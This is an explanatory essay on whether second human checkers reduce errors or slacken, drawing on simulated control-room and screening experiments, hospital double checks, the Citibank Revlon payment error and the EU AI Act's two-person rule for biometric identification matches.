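Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin built a simulated control room to measure effort that a real employer cannot see. Participants had to click on anything they wanted to check, so the researchers could count each person's checks and compare people who worked alone with people who believed a partner was checking too.

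### Thirty-six people in a simulated chemical plant

In 2016, Cymek and colleagues gave 36 people three jobs to do at once on a computer. The participants mentally calculated orders for chemicals, drained and refilled a cooling system, and supervised an automatic system that diagnosed one reaction chamber after another. For example, the system might report that a chamber was too hot and that it would lower the temperature. To verify a diagnosis, a participant had to click on two buttons that revealed the raw data. A chamber disappeared after five seconds unless the participant started a check, and each click added three seconds. The experimenters told participants that the system was reliable but not perfect, though it diagnosed all 144 chambers correctly.

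One group worked alone. In the other group, each person met a partner, who then sat at the next desk behind a partition. The experimenters told them that both partners were responsible for checking the automatic system, and that only the pair's joint result would be judged. If one partner spotted a fault, it would count for both. The partners' checks were therefore substitutes, and nobody would find out who had done them.

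The last line of the table shows the calculated performance of a pair if both partners had checked independently and as much as a person working alone.

| | Chambers fully checked, of 144 | Left unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 | 32 |
| Each partner in a pair | 85 | 59 |
| The pair together | 125 | 19 |
| A pair with no loss of effort | 137 | 7 |

Each partner checked a quarter fewer chambers than a person working alone. Together, the pair still checked more chambers than one person did, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can largely cancel the gain from a second operator.

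That conclusion is slightly too strong. With so few participants, a real gain can fail to reach statistical significance, and the best estimate is that the second operator cut the number of unchecked chambers by 40%. With no loss of effort, the cut would have been 78%. On that estimate, slackening removed about half of the benefit, but the experiment was too small to tell whether it removed all of it.

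The change over the session is more worrying. People working alone made more checks as they got used to the task, while partners made slightly fewer. The pairs' lead almost vanished after about the first eight minutes of the 48-minute session, and a real operator's shift lasts hours.

All but one of the participants were students, none had done the task before, and skipping a check could not harm a real plant. Operators with their jobs or lives at stake might well check more. But they also spend far longer with systems that hardly ever fail, which gives them more time to learn that checking rarely finds a problem. Asking participants about their motivation would not have revealed the reduced checking, since those who worked with a partner afterwards reported about as much motivation as those who worked alone.

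### Promising people individual feedback

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reported two further experiments, using a system that did sometimes fail. Among the people with partners, one group was told that only the team's performance would count, while the other expected feedback on their own performance after the session.

People who were judged only as a team made fewer checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer of the failures. Two of them together did no better than one person working alone. People who expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, so their teams did better than a single person.

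Whether a 25% loss cancels the benefit of a second checker depends on how good a lone checker is. If each partner finds a fraction *d* fewer errors than a lone checker would, and their misses are independent, the break-even condition puts the pair level with the lone checker when the lone checker catches a share

*p* = (1 − 2*d*)/(1 − *d*)².

For *d* = 0.25, a lone checker does better than the pair only with a catch rate above 89%. If each partner cuts back by half, the pair always does worse. In the 2016 experiment, lone operators checked 78% of chambers, so each partner would have had to cut back by 32% to cancel the gain from pairing. They cut back by 25%, and the pair stayed somewhat ahead, as expected.

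With or without the feedback, a partner could catch what someone had missed. The feedback changed only whether people expected anyone to look at their own results, and no money depended on it. In this setting, at least, being unable to trace results to individuals mattered more than knowing that somebody else was doing the same job.

This is good news for employers, since reporting people's results to them is easier than redesigning their pay. But the experimenters knew which diagnoses were wrong because they had planted the failures themselves. A benefits office could plant errors too. Airports already do something similar when they project fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage, mainly because screeners who rarely see real threats tend to miss them. The experiments also tested only a single promise in a short session, so reviewers who get the same feedback every month for years may respond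 less.

### Checking after somebody else

Partners in the control room worked at the same time. In hospitals and at airports, the second check often follows the first, and the second checker may or may not see what the first one found. A second checker who sees those findings can go straight to the places the first one marked, while a blind second checker has to do the whole job again.

In 2022, Cymek and Manzey tried both arrangements in another simulated chemical plant, where people checked product quality while doing two other jobs. Cymek (2024) describes the results in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. When the second check was blind, neither partner reduced their effort. Second checkers who saw the verdicts of a partner who made hardly any mistakes checked much less and found fewer of the remaining defects. They did not put the effort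 they saved into their other work. Still, pairs found more defects than people working alone, whether the second check was blind or informed.

Cymek also describes an earlier experiment in which people proofread a document that someone else had already checked. They spent less time and missed more errors if the first reader had been very reliable, but not if the first reader had been less reliable, as the theory of substitute checks predicts.

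Cymek's own two experiments imitated mammograms, the X-rays doctors use to look for breast cancer. Participants searched blurred images for the letter E and had to ignore the letter F. They could sharpen an image only by moving a small window over it, which let the computer record how much of each image they looked at and for how long. Only 32 of the 320 images contained an E. After 36 seconds on a set of four images, the frame turned pink to show that they were taking too long.

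In the first experiment, the second check was blind. In the second experiment, the second checkers saw marks they believed came from their partner, but Cymek had scripted them. For three quarters of the session, the marks were all correct. In the last quarter there were none, as if the partner had grown tired, and the second checkers had to find nine targets without help. The table gives the average results.

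| | Alone | First checker | Second checker | Pair together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind: targets found, of 9 | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.10 | 6.38 |
| Informed: targets found in the last quarter, of 9 | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
| Informed: seconds per image | 7.62 | 8.89 | 7.02 | 16.04 |
| Informed: false alarms in 320 images | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 | 4.28 |

Nobody slackened in the blind experiment. One person found 40% of the targets, and pairs found 71%, more than the 64% or so expected from two people working independently. Slackening would have done little damage anyway, because the search was so hard. When a lone checker finds only 40% of the targets, each member of a pair can find 44% fewer before the pair does worse than one person.

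The informed second checkers spent about a fifth less time on each image than the first checkers. They did not spend significantly less than people working alone, and they found about as many targets. Cymek suggests that they reduced their effort less than the second checkers in the 2022 study because they had no other tasks to attend to. If so, the 2022 result applies better to a busy office.

Cymek calculated the pair's score of 6.06 in the informed experiment by combining the targets that real first checkers had found with those that second checkers found in unmarked images. No second checker saw a real partner's marks, so the score does not measure how an informed pair would perform.

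The informed second checkers, who could see their partner's marks, raised far fewer false alarms than anyone else, perhaps because they became reluctant to mark anything a reliable partner had passed. This caution would have some value in a benefits office, where a false alarm means blocking a correct recommendation, but it would also make people slow to object when the partner was wrong.

First checkers spent longer on each image when they knew their marks would go to somebody else (8.89 seconds, against 7.62 for people working alone), although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. An office could try to keep this effect without encouraging the second caseworker to skim by hiding the first verdict until the second has been entered, then showing both verdicts to both people.

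### Following a robot

A team from the same university tested whether people also check less carefully after a machine has checked. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), 42 students looked for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards, uncovering each image with the mouse as in the mammogram task. They worked either alone or after an industrial robot arm called Panda, which had supposedly already inspected the boards and marked the defects in red. In fact, the robot only moved a webcam over some boards, and the experimenters had decided its marks in advance.

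The robot, Panda, marked every defect correctly in the first three quarters of the session and missed five in the last quarter. People working after the robot found 3.30 of those five on average, while people working alone found 4.23. Both groups uncovered around 90% of the images, took the same time and said they had tried hard. The researchers think the people who followed the robot kept moving the mouse as before but paid less attention to what it uncovered. An office that counted opened records or minutes on screen would not notice such a change.

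The finding is based on five defects and a small sample. The researchers report p = 0.029, but their test statistic corresponds to about 0.07 in a test that allows for a difference in either direction. They also had no group that followed a human partner, so the drop may have come from social loafing or from the complacency people develop towards any machine that is usually right. A comparison with Cymek's experiment suggests complacency, because second checkers there, who believed that the marks came from a person, did about as well in the last quarter as people working alone.

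The robot and a person together still missed far fewer defects than a person alone. A person working alone missed about 19 of the 96 defects. If people left the robot's correct marks in place, the pair missed 1.7. The pair would have missed 0.8 if the person had searched as attentively as somebody working alone. Slackening roughly doubled the number of missed defects, but from a very low level.

These results are dated in one respect, because Panda's marks came without reasons, while a present-day AI system can write a fluent justification for each recommendation. That justification might help a reviewer spot a mistake or persuade the reviewer to accept one. The researchers left AI systems without a body to later studies. But the order of work is the same in the benefits office, where the AI system recommends and the caseworkers check. Both caseworkers are therefore informed second checkers,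 even if neither sees the other's verdict. If both relax because the AI is usually right, they will tend to miss errors in the same files.

### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals have the longest record of second checks outside the laboratory. Many require two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it to a patient, especially if the patient is a child or the drug is dangerous. Policies usually call for an independent check, in which each nurse works out the drug and the dose without hearing the other's answer. In a "primed" check, one nurse tells the other what to expect, for instance by reading out the dose and asking for confirmation.

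Nurses on the wards rarely check independently. In 2016, trained observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. The hospital's written policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of those doses and explained how to do one. The nurses did an independent check for 36 of them (1%), a primed check for 3,296, and an incomplete check or none for the other 231.

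A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared what the nurses gave with the patients' records. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. These counts include every departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy except timing errors, so many were harmless. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the data were compatible with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher.

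For another 1,577 doses, the hospital let the nurses decide whether to ask for a second check, and they asked 416 times. The doses for which they asked had 29 errors per 100, against 37 for the others, a significant difference. A requested check may get more attention than one that a rule imposes. But nurses were also more likely to ask when they weren't doing something else, which could lower the error rate even if the check did nothing. Since nobody assigned the checks at random, the observers could not separate these explanations.

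Whether or not the checks worked, they took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes each, or about 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital.

Primed checks can fail completely in an emergency. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were already present and still correctable when nurses double-checked the medicine. The nurses corrected none of them. In 14 cases, the two nurses checked the step that was wrong and did not notice the error. In another simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff giving an opioid performed a median of one of the seven items in the double check.

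Free-riding is only one possible reason why nurses skip or shorten the second check. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of the reasons and of how hospitals have tried to prevent the problem. The main reasons included interruptions, time pressure, crowded medicine rooms, having no colleague free and believing that the particular dose was safe. They also note that two checkers may each leave the responsibility to the other, and that a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one. Hospitals often record only that a second check took place.

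The hospital's instructions to the second nurse make a large difference to the errors they notice. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, lists a 2010 simulation in its article *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*. Second nurses using a checklist noticed 15% of the cases in which the medicine was about to go to the wrong patient. They noticed 80% when the checklist also prompted them to verify the patient's identity. Only the instructions changed, while the nurses' stake and their colleague stayed the same.

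### Trials with planted errors

Researchers plant errors in simulations because they have to know where the errors are to measure how many a second nurse catches. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to use either single or double checks while treating a simulated patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Two of the 22 single-check pairs (9%) and seven of the 21 double-check pairs (33%) caught a wrong dose. In the single-check group, 54% of pairs caught a wrong vial, compared with 100% in the double-check group.

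Two nurses checking independently, each as accurate as the single-check group, would have caught 17% of the wrong doses and 79% of the wrong vials. The double-checking pairs caught more of both, so this trial gives no sign of free-riding, although the numbers are small. Four of the single-check pairs chose to double-check anyway, which probably made the difference between the groups look smaller than it was. Two thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the wrong dose.

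*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) reports a larger trial of independent checks specifically, in which 82 nurses from two children's hospitals took part in 41 two-hour simulations. Each pair did both single and independent double checking, in random order, and the pairs had 640 chances in all to catch an error. The right-hand column of the table shows what two nurses would have caught if their misses were independent and neither reduced their effort.

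| Nurses | Single check | Independent double check | Two checks with no slackening |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Experienced nurses got most of the calculated benefit of a second check. Early-career nurses got none, and their pairs caught slightly fewer errors than nurses working alone, though the difference was well within chance. This shortfall need not mean that they made less effort, because two inexperienced nurses may lack the same knowledge and so miss the same errors.

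The researchers therefore also compared how many errors each nurse caught when checking alone and when checking first of two. Early-career nurses caught 26% more when alone. Shared gaps in knowledge cannot explain the difference, because the comparison leaves out the second nurse's work. These nurses apparently relied on the second checker, or had less confidence in their own judgment when a colleague was present.

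The early-career nurses did at least as well as their seniors when they worked alone, so they were not generally lazy. A hospital that pairs its least experienced staff for extra safety may therefore be using double checks where they help least. The independent check also added about five minutes to each set of medicines. The researchers concluded that it may be unsuitable as a universal rule, and they would rather improve the single check.

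Single nurses and pairs both probably caught a larger share of the planted errors than they would of real errors on a normal shift, because they knew they were in a simulation and met errors far more often. People who search for something rare tend to miss it when it does appear, a pattern Cymek describes in cancer and weapons screening. The trial doesn't show whether rarer errors would reduce a pair's detection rate more than a single nurse's.

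### Other industries and emergency rooms

Reviews of the research have been cautious about second checks. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) covered 13 hospital studies, of which only three were of good quality, according to Zhao and colleagues. One of the three found fewer errors with double checks, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule. An older comparison, described in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two nurses and 2.98 with one. That is a reduction of more than a quarter, but the researchers who made the comparison doubted that so small an absolute difference mattered to patients.

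In *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) found only nine studies from outside healthcare. Two were on aviation, three were on chemical manufacturing, and four were psychological experiments on proofreading and visual search. None found that two people detected errors better than one.

This is a striking result for a practice that dangerous industries have used for decades, but it rests on a few mostly small studies. Small studies can miss a real gain, and the 2016 control-room experiment may have done so. The review also appeared before Cymek's mammogram experiments, in which pairs clearly did better than people working alone.

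The best field evidence for a second checker comes from emergency doctors. Bejaimal and Cheung (2018), in *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events*, summarise a trial in which emergency departments switched, in random order, between their usual practice and systematic cross-checks between two doctors. Cross-checking significantly reduced adverse events, mainly by reducing near misses. A single doctor commonly manages an emergency patient and has to decide quickly on incomplete information (ACEP Now, *Cross-checking between emergency physicians reduces adverse events*). One person deciding in a hurry leaves many errors for a second to find, so a colleague's opinion could help a good deal and any slackening could do little harm.

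## The four-eyes rule in banks and the Citibank payment of 2020

Banks have relied on second approvals since long before anyone studied them, and outsiders rarely learn how an approval went wrong. One exception is a payment of about $900 million that Citibank made by mistake in August 2020. The lawsuit that followed produced a detailed record of what three employees saw and believed when they approved the payment.

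### What banks mean by four eyes

Banks use "four-eyes rule" for several requirements. The broadest is that "business has to be effectively conducted by at least two individuals" (quoted in Schickora, *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, 2011). The European Union's Capital Requirements Directive makes this a condition of a bank's licence, so that no single manager can commit the whole bank.

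For payments, the four-eyes rule requires one person to enter a transaction and another to approve it. The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, advises banks not to let one employee both approve a payment and send it. Separating these tasks mainly prevents fraud, since a clerk who invents a payee then needs an accomplice, but it should also catch typing errors.

For larger or riskier loans, German supervisors require two votes in favour, one from the department that brings in the business and one from a department independent of it. If the votes differ, the bank must refuse the loan or pass the decision to someone more senior. Supervisors require the second vote because people who bring in loans tend to judge them favourably.

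A lazy second approver weakens a bank's protection against fraud less than its protection against error. Suppose a clerk could steal 10,000 euros but would lose a job worth 200,000 if caught. The theft stops being attractive once the chance of being caught exceeds about 5%, so reading one payment in twenty at random is just enough to deter it. An approver who does this catches only 5% of honest mistakes, and the fear of being caught doesn't make those mistakes less common.

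### Bribery in the laboratory

The laboratory tests of the four-eyes rule concern bribery rather than attention. In Schickora's experiment, 192 people in Munich played a game in which a briber could send money to an official. The official could refuse the money, keep it and do nothing, or return the favour at a cost to the public. In some sessions two officials decided together. If they still disagreed after seeing each other's choices and chatting for a minute, the honest option took effect, so either could veto a corrupt deal.

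With one official, 25% of the possible corrupt deals succeeded. If two officials had decided independently, each behaving as a lone official would, about 6% would have succeeded. The actual figure for pairs was 47% when each official received as much as a lone one would have, and 42% when the two split the bribe. Schickora concludes that pairs were better at seeing that a steady exchange of bribes and favours was profitable over the ten rounds, and that talking about profit reduced their concern for the public. The same people dealt with each other in every round, so they had time to build trust.

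Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the second person on the briber's side. This had no effect when people played once but led to smaller bribes when they played repeatedly. In *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015) ran an experiment in China and Germany and found that groups were more corrupt than individuals, both when offering and when receiving bribes.

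A second official may therefore be a weaker guard against bribery than people who rely on the four-eyes rule assume, at least when the two officials can talk and expect to keep working together. These experiments provide little evidence about mistakes, because officials in the game know what accepting the money means and don't have to find an error.

### How 894 million dollars left the bank

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. The following account comes mainly from *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP* (2022), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, took its facts almost word for word from the trial judge.

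On 11 August 2020, some of the lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for a new one. Revlon decided to pay all the lenders the interest due so far, about $7.8 million. In Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, the easiest way to do this, and perhaps the only one, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff then had to direct the principal, about $894 million, to an internal "wash account" so that the money stayed in the bank.

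Flexcube sent every payment out of the bank unless somebody overrode that default. To keep the principal in the bank, the manual required staff to set three fields, FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, to the wash account. All three of the people who handled the payment believed that setting PRINCIPAL was enough.

Citibank required "six eyes" for such a payment: a maker to enter it, a checker to verify it and an approver to give final consent. The maker, Santhosh Kuppusamy Ravi, and the checker, Arokia Raj, worked for Wipro, an Indian contractor. The approver, Vincent Fratta, was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware.

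| Person | What he did | What he had to go on | What he assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravi, maker | Set PRINCIPAL to the wash account and left the other two fields alone | The instructions and the Flexcube menu | One field would keep the principal in the bank |
| Raj, checker | Reviewed the entry, asked Fratta for approval, then released the payment | Ravi's entry and email, then a warning on his screen | The warning referred to the interest |
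| Fratta, approver | Approved by email | Raj's note that the principal was set to the wash account | The team had overridden the default |

Ravi finished at 5:45 p.m., and Raj confirmed the completed payment shortly after six. Two reviews and the release therefore took little more than 15 minutes. Fratta's approval read, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

Raj saw the warning that "funds will be sent out of the bank" only after Fratta had approved the payment. It did not show the amount, and he clicked "yes" to continue. The same warning would have appeared if everything had been correct, because he meant to send the interest out of the bank. At 6:53 p.m. Ravi sent him screenshots that listed both the $7.8 million and the $894 million as paid. Ravi saw nothing wrong, because he thought the larger figure was the transfer to the wash account.

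Some lenders returned about $385 million when Citibank asked, while others kept about $500 million. A district court ruled in 2021 that those lenders could keep the money, but the Second Circuit overturned the ruling in September 2022 because the lenders' managers had notice of the mistake and the loan was not yet due.

### Free-riding or a shared mistake

The best evidence that the three men shared a misunderstanding is what they did the next morning. At about nine, Raj began a routine comparison of the previous day's debits and credits, and by 9:37 he had told Fratta that the principal seemed to have gone out. All three now had good reason to check the settings closely, but they still thought the settings were right. Fratta warned his team that Flexcube was "not working properly", and he and Ravi sent the technical staff screenshots that they believed showed a correct entry. Fratta learned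 about the other two fields only later that day.

The team's messages aren't perfect evidence of what they believed, because people who have just lost $894 million have a motive to blame the software. But the trial judge accepted that the belief was genuine, and by that afternoon Fratta was telling colleagues that the team had made a processing error. He later testified that he was "one of the humans responsible for the error", according to Banking Dive, a trade news site.

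If all three men misread the menu in the same way, reading it more attentively would not have helped. Their errors were also not independent, because they shared a belief about the software and a chain of command. Raj had told Ravi to process the payment, and Raj worked under Fratta's supervision, according to FX News Group's *Citibank presents witness list in $900M payment error lawsuit*. If one of them misunderstood something about Flexcube, the others had probably learned the same thing in the same place.

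Raj still had the same employer and pay the next morning, but he caught the error because he was comparing amounts of money, which did not require knowing what the three fields meant.

The misunderstanding doesn't rule out free-riding. The correct procedure was in the manual, and any of the three could have looked it up. Their failure to do so isn't in itself a sign of shirking, because people who feel sure of a procedure don't look it up even when working alone. But each may have felt sure partly because the others were there. Ravi could expect Raj to know the software, Raj could take Fratta's approval as confirmation, and Fratta could expect the people who used Flexcube to understand it. When one person learns how the software works, everyone benefits, because that person can correct the others. The free-riding may therefore have happened months earlier, when nobody took the trouble to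 learn the rule.

The ruling describes Fratta's approval but not which screens he opened first or how long he spent on them, so we can't tell from it how carefully he checked. The table lists evidence that would help distinguish the two explanations.

| Evidence | If approvers were free-riding | If they shared a misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|
| Give the same entry to approvers who work alone | More of them notice the unset fields | They approve it too |
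| Plant an error that everyone understands, such as a wrong amount | Approvers miss it more often after a checker than when alone | They catch it as often as when alone |
| Compare the manual pages people open when alone and in a chain | They open fewer in a chain | They open the same pages in both |
| Teach the team about the three fields | Approvers still miss other errors | This type of error stops |

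Misunderstanding and free-riding could both have contributed to the loss. The misunderstanding is enough to explain it on the evidence in the ruling, while the case for free-riding rests on what is missing from the record. Fratta could have been as diligent as his team expected and still approved the payment.

### A signature is not a reading

Citibank's three-person procedure made clear who had approved the payment, whereas an office that sees only a joint verdict cannot tell who was responsible for it. Nor did the approvers share one liability, as joint auditors may. But the record of an approval doesn't show how carefully each person checked, and the same is true of the record left when two people confirm an AI system's match.

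Even with a complete log of thousands of approvals, a bank has almost no information about how carefully an approver checks. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is wrong when it reaches the approver, a careful approver stops 90% of the wrong ones, a hasty approver stops 50%, and neither rejects a correct payment. After 10,000 payments, the careful approver will have rejected about nine and the hasty one about five, a difference that luck could easily produce.

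The order of the signatures also matters. In the invented example, suppose the maker gets one payment in 100 wrong and the checker catches nine in ten of those errors, so only one payment in 1,000 reaches the approver with an error. Careful reading takes effort worth 5 euros per payment to the approver. If every missed error led to dismissal, which would cost the approver 200,000 euros, careful reading would be worth 80 euros per payment and the approver would do it.

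But most missed errors don't end that way. Recipients usually return money sent by mistake, and colleagues can often correct the books the next day. If the approver loses the job over only one missed error in 50, careful reading is worth 1.60 euros, too little to justify the effort. Without the checker, careful reading would be worth 16 euros, enough to justify the effort, because errors would be ten times as common.

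For the bank, however, careful reading by the approver is worthwhile if an average missed error costs more than 12,500 euros, since such reading costs 5 euros per payment and prevents four errors in every 10,000 payments. At Citibank, a single error put about $500 million in dispute. Penalties on the bank don't close the gap between its incentives and the approver's, because the approver doesn't bear a proportionate share of them. American regulators fined Citibank $400 million in October 2020 for widespread failures in risk management and internal controls, and Banking Dive thought the Flexcube weakness might have contributed.

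An approver also has decent reasons to trust a good checker. A manager who has seen a team process hundreds of payments correctly is right to think the next one is probably correct, and asking to see the working can look like an accusation. Raj's request to Fratta already contained the conclusion, so it invited him to agree, as a nurse invites a colleague to agree by reading out a dose. In Cymek's proofreading example, people missed more errors after a very reliable first reader, which suggests that reviewers check less carefully when their colleagues are good.

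A harsher penalty would make approvers more careful about errors they know how to look for, but Fratta still would not have known about the two missing fields. According to American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case*, Jane Fraser, who became Citigroup's chief executive after the payment, called it a "massive unforced error" and pointed to manual processes that needed automating. She was proposing to remove opportunities for error rather than add a fourth person to the process.

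A bank could also have the approver type in how much money should leave the bank, rather than only consent to the payment. The software could then compare that figure with the payment total before releasing the money. Fratta would presumably have typed about $7.8 million, and the software was about to send more than a hundred times as much. This check would have worked even though all three men misunderstood the menu, and even if Fratta had hardly looked at the entry.

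It would work less well as a measure of effort. An approver could copy the figure from the checker's email, along with any mistake in it. To prevent that, the approver would have to work out the figure from the client's instructions before seeing the checker's. Unlike a signature, a wrong figure would then show the bank that the approver had misread the instructions or not read them.

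## The EU AI Act's two-person rule for biometric identification

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act covers AI systems that identify people from a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database of photographs. An organisation must not act on such an identification until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet measure how well it works.

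### What the rule requires

The Act calls the organisation that uses an AI system the deployer and the company that supplies it the provider. The current text of Article 14, published by the European Commission, requires the provider either to build safeguards into the system or to specify ones for the deployer to carry out. For instance, the software could keep a match locked until two people had confirmed it under their own logins. Both people need "the necessary competence, training and authority".

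The rule covers remote biometric identification. Recital 17 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, defines this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The European Commission gives the example of comparing a face from security-camera footage with pictures indexed from the internet. The rule does not cover a camera at a stadium entrance that checks for banned fans, because people step in front of it to get in, so a fan turned away by mistake has no right to a second check under this rule. According to the European Commission, the rule also does not cover software that helps investigators sort footage from a crime scene, if it does not match anyone against an outside database.

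The rule also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. In those fields, EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person requirement by law if they consider it disproportionate. The rest of Article 14 still applies, so people must be able to oversee the system and override it. But police in one country could act on a single officer's confirmation while police in a neighbouring country needed two.

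Recital 73 explains how to apply the rule, though recitals only guide the interpretation of an EU law and are not binding on their own. According to the text reprinted by DATUREX, a data-protection firm in Dresden, the two people may come from one or more organisations, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it "could be sufficient" for the system to record the separate verifications automatically in its logs.

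### When it starts

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus. The regulation left Article 14 unchanged but moved the start date for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider put a system on the market before the start date, the rule applies only once the design changes significantly, and the provider may keep selling more units of the same model. For systems meant for public authorities, providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A private company that buys an older model could therefore use it indefinitely with one checker or none without breaking this rule.

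### Where "separately" came from

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 already required two people to verify and confirm an identification. The word "separately" came from the member states' governments. It appears in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), a compromise draft that France circulated in January 2022 while it chaired the negotiations. According to the covering note, the drafters added the word "to ensure the effectiveness" of human oversight of biometric identification.

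The governments also argued over which systems to cover. In 2021 they dropped the word "remote" because they found it confusing. Biometric Update's *New compromise on AI Act redefines biometric recognition conditions* reports that they restored it in 2022 after realising that the Act would otherwise cover fingerprints. That November, a later text from the Council of the European Union listed changes meant to give police more flexibility in using high-risk AI. The exception in Article 14(5) serves the same purpose.

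Article 14 does not define "separately", and the two explanations of it suggest different readings. If the word is meant to make oversight effective, each person should reach a verdict independently. If two automatic log entries are enough, a deployer could comply by having a second person click "confirm" after seeing that the first had done so. The Commission must publish guidelines on this part of the Act, which could settle the question, but the Omnibus sets no date for them.

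### Two people and one match

Suppose a railway company may lawfully use cameras to look for people it has banned from its stations, and one match in five is false. Carefully comparing the two pictures catches 80% of the false matches, and a glance catches 40%. Careful comparison takes effort worth 3 euros, and nobody rejects a correct match. If staff approach the wrong person, everyone who confirmed the match bears a penalty worth 100 euros.

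Someone who checks alone will compare the pictures carefully, because this avoids 8 euros in penalties. When two people check the same match, their checks are substitutes, since one refusal is enough to stop the company from acting. Careful comparison is then worth 4.80 euros to a person whose colleague only glances, but 1.60 euros if the colleague is careful. Most likely, one will be careful and the other will glance, and together they will catch 88% of the false matches. But the rule does not assign these roles. If each believes the other is being careful, both will glance, and they will catch 64%.

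Article 14(5) itself provides no penalty, reward or feedback for the two people. The Act's fines fall on "operators", meaning the providers, deployers and other businesses or authorities involved. If the railway company adds none of its own, its staff have no material reason to do more than glance. One person would then catch 40% and two would catch 64%.

In this example, a second person helps whether or not the company holds its staff responsible. The rule does harm if it leads the company to replace one person who answers for mistakes with two who don't, because the catch rate then falls from 80% to 64%. Under the police exception, going from two officers to one lowers the catch rate by 8 percentage points if officers answer for wrongful confirmations and by 24 points if they don't, so the exception is most dangerous in a force that never follows up its mistakes.

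Requiring a second person also blocks more correct matches, which gives some weight to the argument that the rule can be disproportionate. If each checker wrongly refuses one correct match in 20, a pair blocks almost one in ten. For a police force looking for a dangerous person, those missed matches may matter more than a few extra false ones.

### Blind, in sequence or side by side

The simplest way to comply is to do the checks in sequence, with the second person seeing only the matches the first has confirmed. If 20 of 100 matches are false and a careful first person rejects 16 of those, the second person sees 84 matches, of which four are false. In a blind check, both people judge all 100 matches, and neither sees the other's verdict until both have answered.

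The table shows how much careful comparison is worth to the second person per match if the first person is careful. In the right-hand column, the company penalises each person for every false match they confirm, even if the colleague refuses it.

| | Penalty only if staff approach the wrong person | Penalty for every personal miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 1.60 euros | 8 euros |
| In sequence | 1.90 euros | 1.90 euros |

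If the company judges only the joint result, hiding the first person's verdict gives the second person no more reason to check carefully. It is slightly worse than checking in sequence, because the second person spends some effort on matches the first has already rejected. Blind checking helps when the company also judges each person's own verdicts. Both people then compare carefully and catch 96% of the false matches. If they check in sequence instead, the second person still only glances, because the first has removed most of the errors, and the pair still catches only 88%.

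These calculations leave out psychology, which favours blind checks more clearly. In the Berlin experiments, people checked less when they could see a reliable partner's verdicts, but not when they checked blind. However, a blind check hides only the colleague's verdict, so both people still see the system's output and may trust it too much. The Act recognises this risk in Article 14, which requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system.

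Blind checking also takes more work, because the second person must also judge the matches the first refused. In the example, that means 100 comparisons instead of 84. A deployer trying to avoid "unnecessary burden or delays" will be tempted to skip the extra 16, particularly when the person on camera is about to leave the station.

Two people could also look at one screen together. Each can see whether the other is paying attention, which may keep both alert. But whoever speaks first is likely to influence the other, as when one nurse reads out a dose and asks a colleague to agree. If the second person always goes along with the first, the pair catches no more errors than one person would. This arrangement also fits the Act's wording worst, because people who reach a verdict together have hardly verified it separately.

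Recital 73 lets the system's operator be one of the two people. This is likely to create a further problem, because the operator may have chosen the picture and run the search, and may want the search to have succeeded. Ideally, the second person should work for a different organisation, which the recital allows. But if the two organisations split the blame for a mistake, each has less at stake, as with two audit firms that sign one report.

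### Faces that look alike

The figures so far assume that the two people's misses are independent. That is optimistic for face searches, because a search returns the database pictures that most resemble the person on camera. Some false matches will involve people so alike that no number of checkers could tell them apart using the pictures.

A deployer could avoid this problem by giving the two people different evidence. One could compare the faces while the other checked whether the person in the database could have been in that place at that time. The word "separately" allows this but does not require it. If the second kind of evidence can expose errors that the first can't, each person would have more reason to work carefully even when the other does too.

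### When someone refuses

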